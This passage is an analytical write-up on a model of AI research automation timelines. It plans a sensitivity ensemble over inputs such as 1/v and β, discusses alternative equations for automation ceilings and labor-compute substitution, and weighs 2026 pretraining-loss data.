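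But late dates also occur outside that corner. In the table, the date moves to 2038 when 1/v is at the top of its range, even with β at its midpoint. Similarly, the median in the one-input plot for 1/v reaches 2036 while β varies as usual.

The higher β is, the lower 1/v can be and still push the date past the start of 2036. With the other inputs at their midpoints, 1/v must exceed about 3.65 at a β of 0.65, 3.1 at a β of 0.9, and just under 3 at a β of 1. If β is below about 0.5, no value of 1/v in the range is high enough. The combinations that give a date past the start of 2036 fill about a fifth of the rectangle formed by the two ranges, six times the area of the corner. Symmetric triangular draws would land there about 11 percent of the time, or roughly four times in 40.

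So the remark is too strong if it refers to the ranges in the note. Slow automation is enough unless β is low, but a high β is not enough when 1/v is middling. Moving the threshold to the end of 2036 would raise the required 1/v at middle β only to about 3.9. These figures come from a slice through the box, and an ensemble would show how far the other inputs move the curve.

### The ensemble, step by step

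Before changing anything, the analyst reproduces the published result by running the notebook's own draws and checking that the median falls in 2032. This catches errors in copying the equations and shows how the notebook treats compute growth in 2029.

**2. Input ranges.** The ranges for 1/v, β and the two returns can stay as they are, which keeps the results comparable. The ranges for the other two inputs need more thought.

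Software efficiency growth is fixed at 5-fold a year, although METR calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two key uncertainties. A range centered on 5 on a logarithmic axis runs from 2.5-fold, Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth, to 10-fold, the rumored figure that Davidson mentions.

If a fraction f of research is initially automated, the uplift is 1/(1 − f), so the published range means that using AI in January 2026 was equivalent to having between 1.33 and 2 times as many researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year, which would correspond to 29 percent automation if it applied to all research. The speed-up later rose to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

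Kwa (2026) derives a higher estimate from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function (a product of powers), eight times the code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

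Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, which means 60 percent automation, but warns that wordier or barely useful code could bring the true uplift below 2. Even a run that starts at 50 percent in January, with 1/v at its midpoint, reaches only about 58 percent by mid-May. The two kinds of uplift also differ, because one researcher working 2.5 times as fast is probably worth more than 2.5 ordinary researchers. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 for January would cover both views.

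**3. Building the design.** The model now has six inputs and needs little computation, so 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points are a sensible start. The first two columns should be 1/v and β. The analyst saves the table and the seed before running the model.

**4. Run and record.** Each run lasts until 2060 and stores the date of 99 percent automation, along with f and S for every year. Runs that don't reach 99 percent by then get the label "after 2060", because discarding them would remove the latest dates. METR stops its trajectories at 99.9999 percent automation for numerical stability, and the same cutoff works here.

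**5. Label the runs.** A run is "late" if AI has not automated 99 percent of tasks by January 1, 2036. That date is arbitrary, so the analyst repeats the search using 2034 and 2038 instead.

**6. Search with PRIM.** Late runs are the outcome of interest, with 5 percent slices and a minimum box of 5 percent of the runs. Since the boundary slants, PRIM should also get a column for the growth that each run needs in the logarithm of effective compute:

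G = (ln 99 − ln(f/(1 − f))) / v

Here f is the initial share. G combines two inputs exactly as the model does, so a limit on G can replace a series of stepped boxes. G runs from 6.9 to 23.9 over the published ranges. The analyst reports the whole peeling trajectory and tests each limit on a new set of 1,024 points with new scrambling.

**7. Refine the boundary.** The straddle rule needs a continuous outcome. Some runs have no date, so the rule can use ln(f/(1 − f)) at the start of 2036 instead. Every run has this value, and it equals ln 99, or about 4.6, at the boundary. Another 256 runs could be split evenly between points the rule selects and new space-filling points. The share of late runs should be estimated from the space-filling runs alone.

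### Switches for the disputed equations

All 1,024 runs would still use the same two equations. Four switches, each with two settings, cover the main alternatives.

| Switch | Published setting | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on automation | f approaches 100 percent but never reaches it | The curve levels off at 105 percent, so AI eventually does everything |
| Labor and compute | Cobb-Douglas | Limited substitution, so the scarcer one holds back research |
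| Self-sustaining growth | Impossible in the published ranges | Better AI also chooses better experiments |
| Compute after 2029 | Growth slows gradually | Growth falls to 1.25-fold a year at once |

It is better to run the same 1,024 points under all 16 combinations of switches, for 16,384 runs in total, than to divide the points among the combinations. Dividing them would leave 64 runs for each combination, too few for PRIM. Using the same points also lets us compare runs that share a point, which shows the effect of a switch with the inputs held constant.

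The AI Futures Model sets the ceiling for coding at 105 percent by default, and the AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI. In the hand check, going from 37.5 to 99 percent takes a rise of 5.1/v in the logarithm of effective compute under a 100 percent ceiling, but 3.4/v under a 105 percent ceiling. With 1/v at 2.85 and constant growth, the higher ceiling shortens the time from 5.7 years to 3.8.

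In the first equation, L/(1 − f) also becomes infinite when f reaches 1. The alternative therefore needs an estimated cap on labor, such as the amount of work AI systems can do with the available compute.

**Labor and compute.** In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough compute can make up for any shortage of labor. A function with limited substitution is

R = (w × (L/(1 − f))^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ)^((α+ζ)/ρ)

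where w is labor's share, the starting values of both terms are scaled to 1, and ρ is negative. As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the published equation. The AI Futures Model's median for ρ is −0.15. METR expects little effect because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. One reader who tried the extreme case, where the scarcer of the two sets the pace, found a delay of perhaps two years.

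The assumption about tasks looks weaker. The model allows no substitution between research tasks, but Kwa shows that this is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace the other half, code output could at most double, however fast AI wrote it, because moving all of researchers' time to the other work would only double that work.

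If AI were very fast at the tasks it can do, the AI Futures Model's value for substitution between coding tasks would change effective labor from L/(1 − f) to L/(1 − f)^1.5. At 99 percent automation, effective labor would then be 1,000 times its level without AI, instead of 100 times. The analyst can treat this exponent as a seventh input, ranging from 1 to 1.5. At 1.5, growth can sustain itself in a small part of the box, and the ratio that determines this reaches 1.17 in the most favorable corner.

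If AI gets better at choosing experiments as software improves, research output is multiplied by an extra factor of S^τ. This has the same effect as lowering β by τ, so growth can sustain itself even without further automation when τ exceeds β. With τ at 0.57, this would happen in 38 percent of a uniform range for β, the same share as in Lifland's simulations of the AI Futures Model.

It is unclear from past data whether AI capabilities are already accelerating. Epoch AI saw an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but a single straight line best fit an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools.

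If compute growth drops to 1.25-fold in 2029, the date in the hand check comes about a year later when 1/v is 2.85. The delay would be longer in the full model, since less compute also means fewer experiments.

Modeling a deliberate slowdown requires different equations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a cap on new models would create an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not used. Progress could jump when the cap ends. Reducing the growth of S for two years would leave out this jump. The model would need to split S into the software researchers have discovered and the software in use.

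### Equations that the switches do not reach

All 16 versions multiply S by C, which assumes that a software improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at any scale. In Davidson's invented example, a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. If many improvements work like this, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from software, and none of the ensemble's runs would show this effect.

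The AI Futures Model also leaves out training data, although Patel and Han found that better data improved the efficiency of small models more than better methods did. Lifland suspects that including data would lengthen the model's timelines a bit, according to the AI Futures Project.

Testing the model against the past would be the natural way to choose between equations. METR thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

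### Ranges that events overtake

Nine months after the model came out, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and the timeline model's ranges may not cover these data. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. This sevenfold acceleration also cast doubt on the ranges of the SIE model.

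Within METR's published input ranges, early acceleration is fastest when β and 1/v are at their lowest and the other three inputs are at their highest. Evaluating the integral at those values shows that the growth rate of software efficiency doubles in the first year. At middle values, the growth rate falls slightly.

The sevenfold figure does not apply to software efficiency, because loss also depends on training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

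That stage mattered a lot at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved greatly. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

The break may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. On this account, ordinary human research explains most of the jump, and the fast rate should not last.

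The two explanations call for different changes to the ensemble. A lasting acceleration can be represented by a higher growth rate for S, and a catch-up by a new input, a one-time jump in S during 2026. In the hand check with 1/v at 2.85, doubling the growth rate shortens the wait from 5.7 years to 3.5, while a tenfold jump shortens it only to 4.8. Widening the range for the growth rate in response to the loss data would treat a possible one-time gain as if it recurred every year.
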